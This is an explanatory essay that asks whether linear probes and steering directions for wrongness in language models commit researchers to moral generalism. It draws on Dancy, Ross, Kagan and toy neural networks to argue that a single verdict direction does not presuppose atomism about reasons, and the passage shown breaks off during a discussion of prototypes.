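# Do linear moral directions in AI models presuppose a contested theory of ethics?

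## Background: moral principles, reasons and directions in a network

Moral generalists hold that principles play a fundamental role in morality, and moral particularists deny this. The modern dispute grew out of books by the British philosophers David McNaughton (1988) and Jonathan Dancy (1993). Until recently it concerned only moral philosophers, but it may now bear on research into language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models look for "directions", fixed patterns of numbers along which a model's internal state shifts when a text involves, say, deception or harm. Some also push the internal state along such a direction to change what the model writes. If one fixed pattern marks wrongness in every text, this work might seem to commit researchers to one side of the philosophers' dispute. Whether it does depends on what each field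 means by its terms.

### Principles as standards and as guides

Neither family has a single thesis. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, sorts particularists by how they oppose principles. Some hold that there are no true moral principles, and some only that nobody has good evidence for any. Others, including Dancy in his later work, hold that morality does not depend on there being any. This last claim is logically the weakest, and the debate has moved towards it. It allows that morality may happen to show patterns that someone could write down, so long as morality does not depend on them. A particularist can still be quite sure that a certain act of cruelty was wrong, and can keep rules of thumb that sum up past cases, so particularism is not scepticism about right and wrong.

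Philosophers also distinguish two roles for a moral principle. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, while a guide helps people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may fully explain success there, but it is little use to someone choosing shares, who would do better with the advice to hold a diversified portfolio. Many utilitarians treat their principle, that the right act is the one producing the most happiness, as a standard, and expect people to live by ordinary maxims. Kant seems to have wanted his categorical imperative to play both roles. Applying a guide can take judgment, so a guide need not be an algorithm.

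A generalisation can be true of every possible case and still not be a standard. Most moral philosophers accept that the moral "supervenes" on the non-moral: two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds they occur in, also differ in some non-moral way. So if an act is right, any act that matches it in every non-moral detail, including the details of its world, must also be right. Particularists can accept this generalisation, as Väyrynen explains, because most of those details have nothing to do with why the act was right, and irrelevant detail can ruin an explanation. The principles in dispute must identify the features that explain why an act is right. They must also hold for cases that never happened, which a summary of past cases does not.

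### Ross on conflicting duties

Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and, on the way, gets the chance to help the victims of a serious accident. Nearly everyone agrees that the person should stop and help. A utilitarian explains this by saying that helping does more good. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who gave this example in *The Right and the Good* (1930), explains it by saying that the person has a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty".

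Ross called these prima facie duties but apologised for the phrase, because they are not strictly duties and because "prima facie" wrongly suggests a first impression that might turn out to be an illusion. He meant an objective feature of the situation. An act is prima facie right or wrong because of one component of its nature. If it breaks a promise in order to relieve distress, it tends to be wrong because it breaks the promise and right because it relieves distress. Whether the act is a person's actual duty depends on its whole nature. Ross compared this to physics, where gravity gives a body a tendency to move towards another body but the actual movement depends on all the forces at work. He cautioned that gravity is a cause, whereas the link between lying and wrongness is more like the link between the attributes of a geometrical figure.

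Most philosophers now put the point in terms of reasons, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists this as one of several readings of Ross, and a controversial one. A contributory reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act without settling the verdict, which is the overall judgment that the act is right, wrong or permissible.

Kant and Mill thought that principles determine the verdict about a particular act. Ross thought that general principles hold for contributory reasons and are, on reflection, as self-evident as axioms. But he thought that no principle leads from them to the verdict about a particular act, on which people have only "more or less probable opinions". Dancy denies that principles have a fundamental role even at the contributory level.

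### Holism and the funny remark

Dancy's case against contributory principles starts from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or an opposite reason. A consideration's polarity (many philosophers say "valence") is whether it counts for or against an act. Atomism about reasons is the view that a consideration that is a reason in one case is a reason with the same polarity in every case.

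The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism discusses, is a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it. Sometimes, for example at a graveside, it is a reason to keep quiet, and sometimes it is no reason either way.

Holists have names for the background conditions that affect whether a fact is a reason and how strong a reason it is. An enabler is a condition that lets a fact be a reason. For example, an audience that will appreciate a joke lets its funniness be a reason to tell it. A disabler prevents a fact from being a reason. If the joke would also be offensive, that can mean its funniness gives no reason at all to tell it. Other conditions change only the strength of a reason. An overly sombre mood in the room can be an intensifier, since a joke is then especially welcome, while a company already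 tired of jokes would be an attenuator, making the funniness a weaker reason.

Holism is the claim that any consideration could count differently in some other case, which is consistent with some considerations counting the same way in every actual case. It also requires a firm distinction between a reason and its background. On this view, the fact that the remark is funny is a reason to speak, and the receptive audience is a condition that allows it to be one, rather than a second reason. Some atomists reject this distinction and say that the complete reason is that the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome to those present, and that this larger reason always counts the same way. One worry about this reply is that such large reasons would seldom recur.

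Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a person who has promised to meet a friend at a café and, on the way, sees a child in a burning building. Suppose the reason to save the child weighs 100 units and the promise weighs 25. (The numbers are only for illustration, since philosophers dispute whether reasons have exact weights and whether weights simply add up.) The reason to save the child outweighs the promise, but the promise still weighs 25. A promise extracted by coercion may weigh nothing, even when no other reason competes with it, because the coercion has disabled it. An attenuated promise might weigh 5, and one whose polarity had flipped would weigh minus 25.

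One way to tell whether a reason is outweighed or disabled is to imagine the competing reason gone. Without the fire, the promise to the friend would decide the matter again, but the coerced promise would still give no reason to act. Ross also observed that a person who rightly breaks an outweighed promise still feels compunction and owes the other party some amends. An atomist can accept all this because the outweighed promise keeps its polarity throughout. Atomism does rule out a promise whose weight really drops to zero or below.

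In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and a reason that has only weakened is even harder to distinguish. Schroeder gives an example in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and hurry off, which is a good reason to believe that he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim. Many philosophers judge that what you saw is now no reason to believe that Tom is the thief. But suppose there is a third identical sibling, Tam. Concluding that Tom did it would now be a worse mistake than when Tim was the only other suspect, so some of the reason must have remained after you learned about Tim. Schroeder explains that people usually mention only fairly weighty reasons, so a slight one sounds like none. Väyrynen makes the related point that examples alone cannot show whether a consideration changed its polarity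 or was simply outweighed. Anyone who claims that a consideration changed polarity therefore has to rule out first that it was only weakened or outweighed.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model predicts the next word of a text. It splits the text into words or fragments of words, assigns each a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates the lists, drawing on the text so far. The list for one word or fragment at one layer is called a hidden state, written *h*. It is a vector, with several thousand entries in a mid-sized model, and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space.

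The simplest tool for reading a hidden state is a linear probe. It computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

by multiplying each entry of *h* by a fixed weight, adding up the products and adding a constant *b*. If *h* were (2, −1, 4), with weights (1, 3, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5, the score would be 2 − 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. To build a probe for wrongness, a researcher collects descriptions of acts that people have labelled wrong or not wrong, runs them through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts *w* and *b* until high scores go with the label "wrong". The real test is a set of descriptions that played no part in the fitting. The weights stay the same for every text; only *h* varies.

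A difference-of-means direction takes even less work. The researcher averages the hidden states of the texts that have the property, averages those of the texts that lack it, and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*h*, property present) − mean(*h*, property absent)

Researchers can use the resulting direction to steer the model by changing its hidden state while it runs. Adding the direction turns *h* into *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers the opposite way. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting from *h* its component along *d*. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge.

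### Three meanings of "linear"

These tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in their hidden states. The idea comes from 2013 work on word vectors, in which researchers noticed that the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". The name caught on after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

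Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that papers used the term "linear representation" for at least three different ideas.

One is that a property can be read linearly, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from the hidden state. Whether this succeeds can depend on how the researcher describes the property. Lee and colleagues recall an experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell white pieces from black ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes that tried to tell "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99%. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The probe may also be detecting something else. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in a collection were mostly about men, a probe for French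 could partly be a probe for men.

Another idea is that a property of the output can be changed linearly, by adding the right vector to the hidden state. Ideally, this leaves other properties alone. A vector for gender should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French output more likely. The evidence for this comes from intervening on the model, which a probe alone does not do.

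The third is that a property is one-dimensional, so that every change in it moves the hidden state along the same line. The usual exception is days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A circle takes a plane, so no single direction captures it. Researchers disagree on whether to call this linear. Lee and colleagues count it against the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a linear direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, regard a two-dimensional feature as compatible with linearity because a plane is also a linear object.

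Park and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the three ideas are connected. The proof requires a special way of measuring angles and lengths in the space, and concepts that come in clear pairs, such as male and female. As Lee and colleagues note, it also covers only a model's last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Outside those conditions, evidence for one of the ideas is not automatically evidence for another.

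A probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If someone changes the units of the hidden state so that its first entry is always ten times larger, the first entry of a steering vector computed as a difference of means also grows tenfold. But the first weight of a probe must shrink to a tenth to keep the probe's score the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat a probe's weights as a displacement of the hidden state without further assumptions about the space.

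The claim that models represent concepts linearly is therefore too loose to test. Lee and colleagues ask that any such claim name the model, the layer, the property and the collection of texts, and say whether it concerns what is present in the hidden state or what the model uses. For a property like wrongness, the choice of texts matters a lot, because somebody has to decide which acts to include and who labels them.

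### The question

A direction that tracks the overall judgment of an act, such as its wrongness, can be called a verdict direction, and one that tracks a single morally relevant feature a contributory direction. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists reported directions of the second kind for deception, harmful behaviour and honesty. Whether researchers commit themselves to generalism when they find a direction in a model, or impose one by steering, may depend on which kind of direction it is and on whether they are reading it or imposing it. It may also depend on whether the principle in question is meant as a standard or only a guide, and on whether considerations such as harm and deception really count against an act in some cases and for it in others.

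## The case that a single moral direction presupposes generalism

No one appears to have published the argument that moral directions in language models presuppose generalism. It would draw on a long debate in ethics over whether reasons combine like weights on a scale. The closest argument in research on models comes from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which found separable linear axes for different kinds of moral concern and takes them as "computational support" for pluralist theories of morality over accounts that reduce everything to harm. That dispute is largely about how people make moral judgments, not what makes acts wrong. But if a model's geometry can support one side of it, someone might reasonably ask whether it also supports one side of the dispute over principles.

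At its strongest, the charge has four premises:

1. A direction gives a property one meaning across all inputs. The same fixed vector measures wrongness in every text.
2. The verdict on an act is a weighted sum of its morally relevant features, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* records whether a feature is present and each *w* is that feature's weight. So each feature keeps its sign and weight in every case.
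3. If features keep their signs in every case, atomism about reasons is true.
4. If atomism is true, so are principles of the form "deception always counts against an act".

It would follow that anyone who relies on a verdict direction has accepted generalism, perhaps without noticing. The argument moves from additivity, the claim that reasons add up to the verdict, to atomism, the claim that reasons keep their polarity from case to case, and then to generalism, the claim that principles play a fundamental role in morality. These claims are different but easy to confuse, and confusing them hides most of what is doubtful in the charge.

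### One scale for every text

The premise about constant meaning describes what researchers do. *Value Entanglement* (2026) computed a morality vector as a difference of means, then projected each test sentence onto that same vector, whatever the sentence was about. This calculation, much like a probe's, gave each sentence a single number for its position on a moral scale, and these numbers correlated with people's moral ratings.

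This practice resembles what Dancy calls "switching arguments", which he objects to in moral philosophy. In these arguments, as Levine explains in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, people decide whether a concept counts for or against something in familiar cases, then carry that verdict over to new ones. For example, someone might argue that anyone who admires conventional marriage because it reflects long-term commitment ought to admire the same commitment in gay relationships. Using a linear probe can look like making a switching argument, because a researcher fits the weights on acts that people have already labelled, then applies them to acts that nobody has labelled. If moral significance does not carry over from case to case, the researcher seems to have no justification for applying the weights to new acts.

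But a switching argument carries over the polarity of a feature, such as commitment, while a verdict direction carries over the reading of the verdict itself. Claiming that one vector measures wrongness everywhere amounts to claiming that a cruel act and a fraudulent act can be wrong in the same sense, and most particularists would agree. The premise doesn't explain why either act is wrong, so it doesn't commit anyone to additivity, atomism or generalism, and the charge depends on the steps that follow.

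### How a weighted sum fixes polarity

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives a formal version of the additive model, before arguing against it. The model breaks a situation down into factors that either obtain or do not. For a trip to the dentist, these might be whether you have a toothache and whether you will have to pay. Each factor has a weight. The sign of the weight gives the polarity of the reason and its size gives the strength. You ought to go if the weighted sum comes out above zero. (Keeling also considers a version in which a sum of exactly zero is enough.)

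To derive fixed polarity, let *x* be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Take two acts that differ only in that one has feature *i*, and let *R* stand for what the other features contribute.

Score without feature *i* = *R*

Score with feature *i* = *R* + *w*ᵢ

Difference = *w*ᵢ

*R* cancels. It could contain a broken promise, a rescued child or nothing at all, and adding feature *i* would still change the score by *w*ᵢ. (Keeling writes −1 for an absent factor instead of 0, which makes the difference 2*w*ᵢ and changes nothing else.)

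Suppose that deception weighs −5, breaking a promise −3 and relieving distress +10. Adding deception to an act with none of these features lowers its score from 0 to −5. Adding deception to an act that breaks a promise to relieve distress lowers its score from 7 to 2. The score drops by 5 both times, but the second act is still right. So the additive model allows deception to make an act wrong in one case and not in another. It rules out deception making an act better or leaving its score unchanged.

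For a feature to change polarity, the formula would need a term that depends on two features together. Suppose the formula adds 2 if a remark is funny and subtracts 6 if it is both funny and made at a graveside. Funniness then raises the score by 2 in a pub and lowers it by 4 at a graveside. No fixed weight for funniness can do that, because it would have to be both positive and negative.

The additive model is appealing partly because it fits the experience of deliberation, in which the toothache counts for an option and the bill counts against it. Keeling cites Roger Crisp, who thinks that moral theory should look for the reason-giving properties that do add up. On that view, a finished theory would be a weighted sum, and a verdict direction might seem to be a rough approximation of one.

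However, additivity requires only that the verdict be the sum of the weights that the reasons have in the case at hand. Those weights could differ in the next case. Keeling describes the model's commitment as separability, meaning that a reason's weight does not depend on what other *reasons* are present. A holist could accept that and still hold that enablers and disablers, which are not themselves reasons, set the weights before they are added. Coercion, for example, would reduce the weight of a promise to zero, and the zero would go into the sum. Atomism follows only if the weights also stay constant across cases. The charge depends on that constancy, which the notation *w*ᵢ assumes by leaving out context. A defender of the charge will say that a fixed direction keeps the weights constant, but that is true only if the numbers in the direction are the weights of reasons.

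### Dancy's attack on fixed polarity

If Dancy is right, the contested view that morality is a weighted sum of ordinary moral features is also false. Dancy originally argued against the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that anyone who judges an act wrong must judge any relevantly similar act wrong too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism, Dancy took Hare's view to imply atomism, which he also found in Ross. Some philosophers think he misread Hare.

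Dancy claims that every consideration is "capable of having its practical polarity reversed" by a change of context. Levine gives several examples. Pleasure is often good, but taking pleasure in watching another person's pain makes matters worse, even if it has no effect on the sufferer. Returning something you borrowed is usually right, but it is wrong to return it to the lender if you learn that he stole it. Telling the truth is generally good, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent even the correct time.

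The time of day is a clever detail. If the agent had asked where a family was hiding, an atomist could say that honesty still counted in favour of answering and that the danger to the family outweighed it. With so trivial a question, it is hard to find anything on the other side that is heavy enough to do the outweighing. (An atomist might still point to the badness of cooperating with the Gestapo at all.)

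One real reversal would refute atomism about the feature involved. It would not establish Dancy's view that every feature can reverse, and the atomist could still propose a different feature. Schwarz, who defends additivity about value, does this with a case about happiness. It seems good that a virtuous person is happy and bad that a vicious person is, so the value of happiness appears to depend on who has it. Schwarz suggests that what matters is whether people have what they deserve. The happy virtuous person does and the happy vicious person does not, so there is no reversal left to explain. He treats additivity as a constraint on how to think systematically about value, so that when the values of someone's chosen features fail to add up, they should choose better features.

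This protects the weighted sum but makes it less informative. Examples can no longer count against additivity, since any apparent counterexample becomes a reason to revise the list. The surviving principles also tend to be about notions that are already moral, such as desert. Among particularists, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept principles that link one moral notion to another, such as the principle that an act's being just always counts in its favour, but Dancy rejects even those.

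Hooker argues that Dancy's distinction between reasons and background conditions such as enablers is unnecessary, and that it would not entail particularism even if it were sound. So the charge could fail either because polarity varies after all or because it varies in a way that principles can accommodate.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

Another objection to the weighted sum does not assume particularism. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised the common practice in ethics of comparing two cases that differ in only one factor to judge whether that factor matters.

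The classic example is James Rachels's argument about killing and letting die, from a 1975 discussion of euthanasia. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's. He concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a typical killing is worse, something else about it must explain why.

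Not everyone shares the intuition. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing harm reports Frances Kamm's reply that killing Smith would be permissible if it would bring the child back to life, but killing Jones for the same purpose would not. Kagan's objection works even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones. According to the encyclopedia's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels assumes that a factor that matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases where it varies and the rest stays constant. Kagan traces this to his "Additive Assumption", that the status of an act is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors.

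Let *k* be the amount that killing, as opposed to letting die, adds to an act's moral status. If status is a sum, everything that Smith and Jones have in common cancels:

status(Smith) − status(Jones) = *k*

If Smith's act is no worse, then *k* = 0. Since *k* is a constant, killing makes no difference in any case. Kagan's counterexample is a second pair of cases, matched just as carefully, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. By the same subtraction, *k* is negative. If the inference were valid for both pairs, killing would be both worse and not worse than letting die, so the inference is valid for neither pair.

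Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* contains pairs that can fill the second role, although he wrote them for a different purpose. In one case, you press buttons to spend $3,400 over four years on video games, fancy beer, dental work and so on, when you could have pressed other buttons to spend the money on saving a child's life. In the other, you receive the same goods for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill judges only the first permissible.

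Another of Hill's pairs is closer to Rachels's own. Jones is about to gas his six-year-old cousin for an inheritance when he notices that an unrelated gas leak will kill the child anyway, and he lets it happen. In the variant, he patches the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill finds the variant at least a bit worse. A critic could say that the Jones who patches the leak has a stronger wish to kill. Hill replies that this stronger wish would be hard to count against him unless killing were already worse than letting die.

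Hill thinks these intuitions conflict with Rachels's and that at least one of them must be mistaken. He rejects Rachels's, arguing that Smith and Jones differ only by luck and that drawing attention to luck makes different acts seem alike. But the intuitions conflict only if killing has to make the same difference in each pair, an assumption Kagan questions. If Kagan is right, Smith may be no worse than Jones even though pressing the deadly buttons is far worse than failing to donate. The counterexample is therefore evidence against additivity but does not refute it, because an additivist could reject one of the intuitions, as Hill does, or find a hidden difference within one of the pairs.

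Kagan also asks why anyone should expect addition rather than multiplication or some other function. Suppose that killing makes an act worse by 60 × *m* units, where *m* is 1 if the death is a side effect of what the agent wants and 0 if the agent is set on it. This rule is only an illustration, and not a very plausible one. Smith and Jones are both set on the boy's death, so the killing adds no badness. The person pressing buttons for beer and dental work is not set on anyone's death, so the killing adds 60 units. The rule fits both intuitions, but it is not additive, because the effect of killing depends on whether the agent is set on the death.

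The rule is still general, however, because it applies to every case, including cases that have never happened, and picks out the features that explain the result. Anyone who believed it would be a generalist, so Kagan's point threatens additivity without supporting particularism. If the 0 in the rule is changed to 0.1, killing makes Smith slightly worse than Jones, which also fits the gas cases. Killing then always counts against an act, but by 6 units in some cases and 60 in others. This version is atomist, because killing's polarity is fixed, though not additive, because its weight varies.

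A particularist has to claim much more than Kagan does. The combinatorial function takes the reasons in a situation and gives the verdict. Selim Berker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks particularists must deny that this function can be written down in any finite form, as a sum or otherwise. He adds that this leaves them unable to explain what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of an act. If they allow a finite function, he argues, they are committed to many exceptionless principles. Berker's argument has critics, but if he is right about what particularists must deny, anyone who believes the function is literally a weighted sum disagrees with them.

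### From fixed polarity to principles

If features did keep their polarity, principles would follow almost directly, because "deception always counts against an act" restates the fixed polarity of deception as a generalisation. This generalisation also looks like a standard, since it names a feature that helps explain why deceptive acts are wrong and leaves out irrelevant detail. The "always" is harder to establish, because atomism is a claim about every possible case. A probe that sorts ten thousand descriptions correctly provides evidence about acts like those described, and holists already allow that some considerations may count the same way in every actual case.

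The weighted sum also limits the morally relevant features to a finite number, *n*. Richard Holton's principled particularism holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Atomism and Holton's view could both be true if there were infinitely many morally relevant features, each with its own fixed polarity, but the weighted sum excludes this possibility.

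If the sum were correct, it would establish a stronger generalism than the charge requires. A weighted sum with a threshold derives the verdict from contributory reasons, which Ross thought no principle could do. But generalism does not require atomism, since a principle can have built-in exceptions.

### Two different sums

The charge is weakest where it moves from the claim that the verdict can be read from a direction to the claim that the verdict is built up by a sum. A linear probe adds up the weighted entries of a hidden state, while the additive model adds up weighted morally relevant features. The two are easy to confuse because both formulas call their weights *w*. The entries of a hidden state are values the network has computed from the text by that layer, not reasons, and the computation can combine features in ways that no weighted sum of them could match.

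One of Keeling's examples shows how far apart the two can be. Two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It detonates only if the switches are in opposite positions. At the moment both are up. Two villains, neither aware of the other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, and not if both or neither do. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the London villain gets through and −1 if not, and let *x*₂ do the same for Chicago. For a weighted sum to give the right answers, four things must hold:

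- both get through: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0
- only London: *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 0
- only Chicago: −*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0
- neither: −*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0

Adding the first line to the last gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. This is the XOR problem from computer science, a standard example of something a single weighted sum cannot compute.

A network with intermediate layers can handle this case. Suppose that one entry of its hidden state holds the product *x*₁*x*₂, which is −1 when exactly one villain gets through and 1 otherwise. A probe that puts a weight of −1 on that entry and 0 on all the others then gives the right verdict on "we ought to panic" every time. The probe uses one fixed direction, yet the London villain's success still reverses its polarity, counting in favour of panic if the Chicago villain fails and against it if he succeeds.

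Keeling notes that an additivist can answer the example on ethical grounds by saying that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that the villains' movements matter only because they bear on that. This reply may defend additivity, but it doesn't defend the charge, because it means that the network computed whether the bomb would go off before the probe was applied, and the direction doesn't show how.

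There is a little evidence about how real models handle moral conflict. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. It also found directions for dilemmas that set two of these concerns against each other. If models built these directions by addition, a dilemma's direction should be mostly a mixture of the directions for its two concerns. A dilemma's direction did overlap with those two directions 2.7 times as much as with mismatched pairs, but most of its variance was specific to the conflict. This is only mild evidence against the view that models sum moral concerns, because the researchers interpret these directions as marking the tension between two concerns, not a judgment about what to do.

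A better test would use Rachels's method. A researcher could write many pairs of texts that differ only in whether the act involves deception, vary everything else from pair to pair, and measure how much the wrongness score changes within each pair. If the model adds up features with fixed weights, deception should raise the score by the same amount in every pair.

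## The case that a verdict direction is compatible with particularism

A model could fail this test and still have a good verdict direction. Deception might raise the wrongness score in one pair of texts and lower it in another, because the direction reflects only the result of what the network has computed by that layer, and that computation can depend on context to any degree. A teacher can mark every essay out of 20 without believing that a metaphor always earns the same number of marks. Likewise, particularists who think that deception counts against some acts and in favour of others can still place all these acts on one scale of wrongness.

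### A network that reverses the polarity of pleasure

The two-villains example assumed a hidden state that already held the product of the two inputs. A moral example shows how a network can build what it needs from ordinary parts.

The pleasure an act would bring is usually a reason to do it. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, reports a case that particularists use to show that it isn't always. Tyler tortures a cat for fun, and his pleasure seems to count against what he is doing. To put this in numbers, let *x*₁ be 1 if someone takes pleasure in an event and 0 if not, and let *x*₂ be 1 if the event is another's suffering and 0 if not. When *x*₁ = 1, pleasure contributes +1 if *x*₂ = 0 and −1 if *x*₂ = 1. When *x*₁ = 0, it contributes 0.

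As with the funny remark, no weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* gives these results, because *w*₁ would have to be 1 when the event is harmless and −1 when it is someone's suffering.

Now add a layer with two hidden units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, a standard operation in neural networks. The score is *h*₁ − *h*₂.

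| Case | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Pleasure should contribute | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless event, nobody enjoys it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless event, someone enjoys it | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Suffering, nobody enjoys it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering, someone enjoys it | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The score is a linear probe with weights (1, −1), so it reads a single fixed direction in the space of hidden states. It is right in all four cases, even though pleasure raises it in one context and lowers it in the other. The hidden layer makes this possible by moving the cases, which sit at the corners of a square in the original plane. It maps both cases without pleasure to (0, 0), innocent pleasure to (1, 0) and cruel pleasure to (0, 1), where a linear score can fit them.

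So far the score covers only what pleasure contributes. Suffering is also bad in itself, so a fuller network might have a third unit, *h*₃ = *x*₂, with a weight of −3. Innocent pleasure then scores +1, suffering that nobody enjoys scores −3, and suffering that someone enjoys scores −4. The direction is now (1, −1, −3), and the score along it represents an overall judgment.

This shows that a single verdict direction doesn't commit anyone to atomism. It gives weaker support to particularism, because the network is so simple. In this network, pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in another's suffering, and many generalists would call that a principle. An atomist could even say that *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the real moral features, since innocent pleasure always counts in favour and cruel pleasure always counts against. To defend particularism, someone would need a network whose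 workings nobody could summarise in a sentence like that.

### Why a linear last layer shows little

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories, and its last layer is usually linear. For each category, this layer computes a weighted sum of the final hidden state, and the network picks the category with the highest sum. Training adjusts the earlier layers so that the correct category gets the highest sum. If the classifier works, a linear probe can therefore read its categories from the final hidden state, whether they are dog breeds or kinds of wrongdoing. Because this follows from the network's design, it isn't evidence about the nature of dog breeds or wrongdoing.

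To choose the next word, a language model scores each word in its vocabulary by multiplying its rescaled final hidden state by a fixed vector for that word. Subtracting the vector for "permissible" from the vector for "wrong" gives a direction that shows which of the two answers the model is more likely to give. Any model of this design that can answer whether an act is wrong or permissible has such a direction.

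Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, describe a method that does the same thing by design. A support vector machine takes data that no straight boundary can divide and maps it into a space with many more dimensions, sometimes infinitely many, where a straight boundary can divide it. The categories may be badly tangled in the features the engineer started with.

Extra dimensions also make linear separation easier to achieve by accident. In a plane, three points can be placed so that a straight line can separate those labelled yes from those labelled no, whatever the labels are. This is impossible with four points, but each extra dimension allows one more. If a model's hidden states have 4,000 entries, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 4,001 texts, including one produced by tossing a coin. A perfect fit to that many training texts, or fewer, is therefore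 not evidence that the hidden states encode moral verdicts.

Success on new texts, by contrast, means that the model's hidden states for wrong acts resemble one another in a way that carries over to acts not used to fit the probe. The design of the last layer doesn't guarantee a direction in the middle layers either, so finding one there is a discovery. But it shows only where the result of the computation can be found. A weighted sum or a far messier process could produce the same direction.

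### The argument from patterns

If a probe judges new cases correctly, its success needs an explanation. Philosophers have long used a similar puzzle, about how people judge new cases correctly, to argue for generalism.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how new facts change people's moral judgments. You learn that an act breaks a promise and judge it wrong. Then you learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and you judge it right. Finally you learn that many more people died as a result, and you judge it wrong again. A language model reading these facts one at a time could do the same along a single direction, with its wrongness score rising, falling and rising again. The example doesn't settle whether breaking the promise changed polarity or was merely outweighed, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept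 that some considerations change polarity. They object instead to the claim that no principles could capture how verdicts depend on facts like these.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out an argument against particularism before criticising it. People learn the word "wrong" from a finite number of examples, yet they can apply it to new acts. According to the argument, the best explanation is that wrong acts share a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms, and that learners come to recognise it. Without such a pattern, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently. And a sufficiently patient person could write down any such pattern as a principle.

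An obvious reply comes from Wittgenstein, who thought that games have no feature in common except being games. Chess resembles draughts, and draughts may resemble a third game in a different respect. Suppose there were only four games, that the first two shared feature *F*₁, the second and third shared *F*₂, and the third and fourth shared *F*₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four would still have something in common, namely having *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃. Unlike a list of the four games, this list of features can help classify a fifth. Tsu objects that nobody has produced such a list for actual games. If the pattern is short enough for a child to learn, it is odd that no adult has managed to state it, and if it is very long, someone needs to explain how the child learned it.

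### Dancy's reply and prototypes

Dancy answered a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). His critics reason that people learn moral concepts from instances, so the instances must be similar, and that only a generalist can allow for the kind of similarity required. Dancy argues that this inference is unsound.

Part of his answer, as Tsu reports, draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. She found that people are quicker to recognise a robin as a bird than to recognise a penguin as one. If they checked every creature for a feature that all birds share, it is not obvious why the penguin would take longer. Rosch proposed that people learn a prototype, a cluster of features that typical members of a category have, and judge other cases by their resemblance to it. A learner could then judge new cases without finding anything they all have in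 common.

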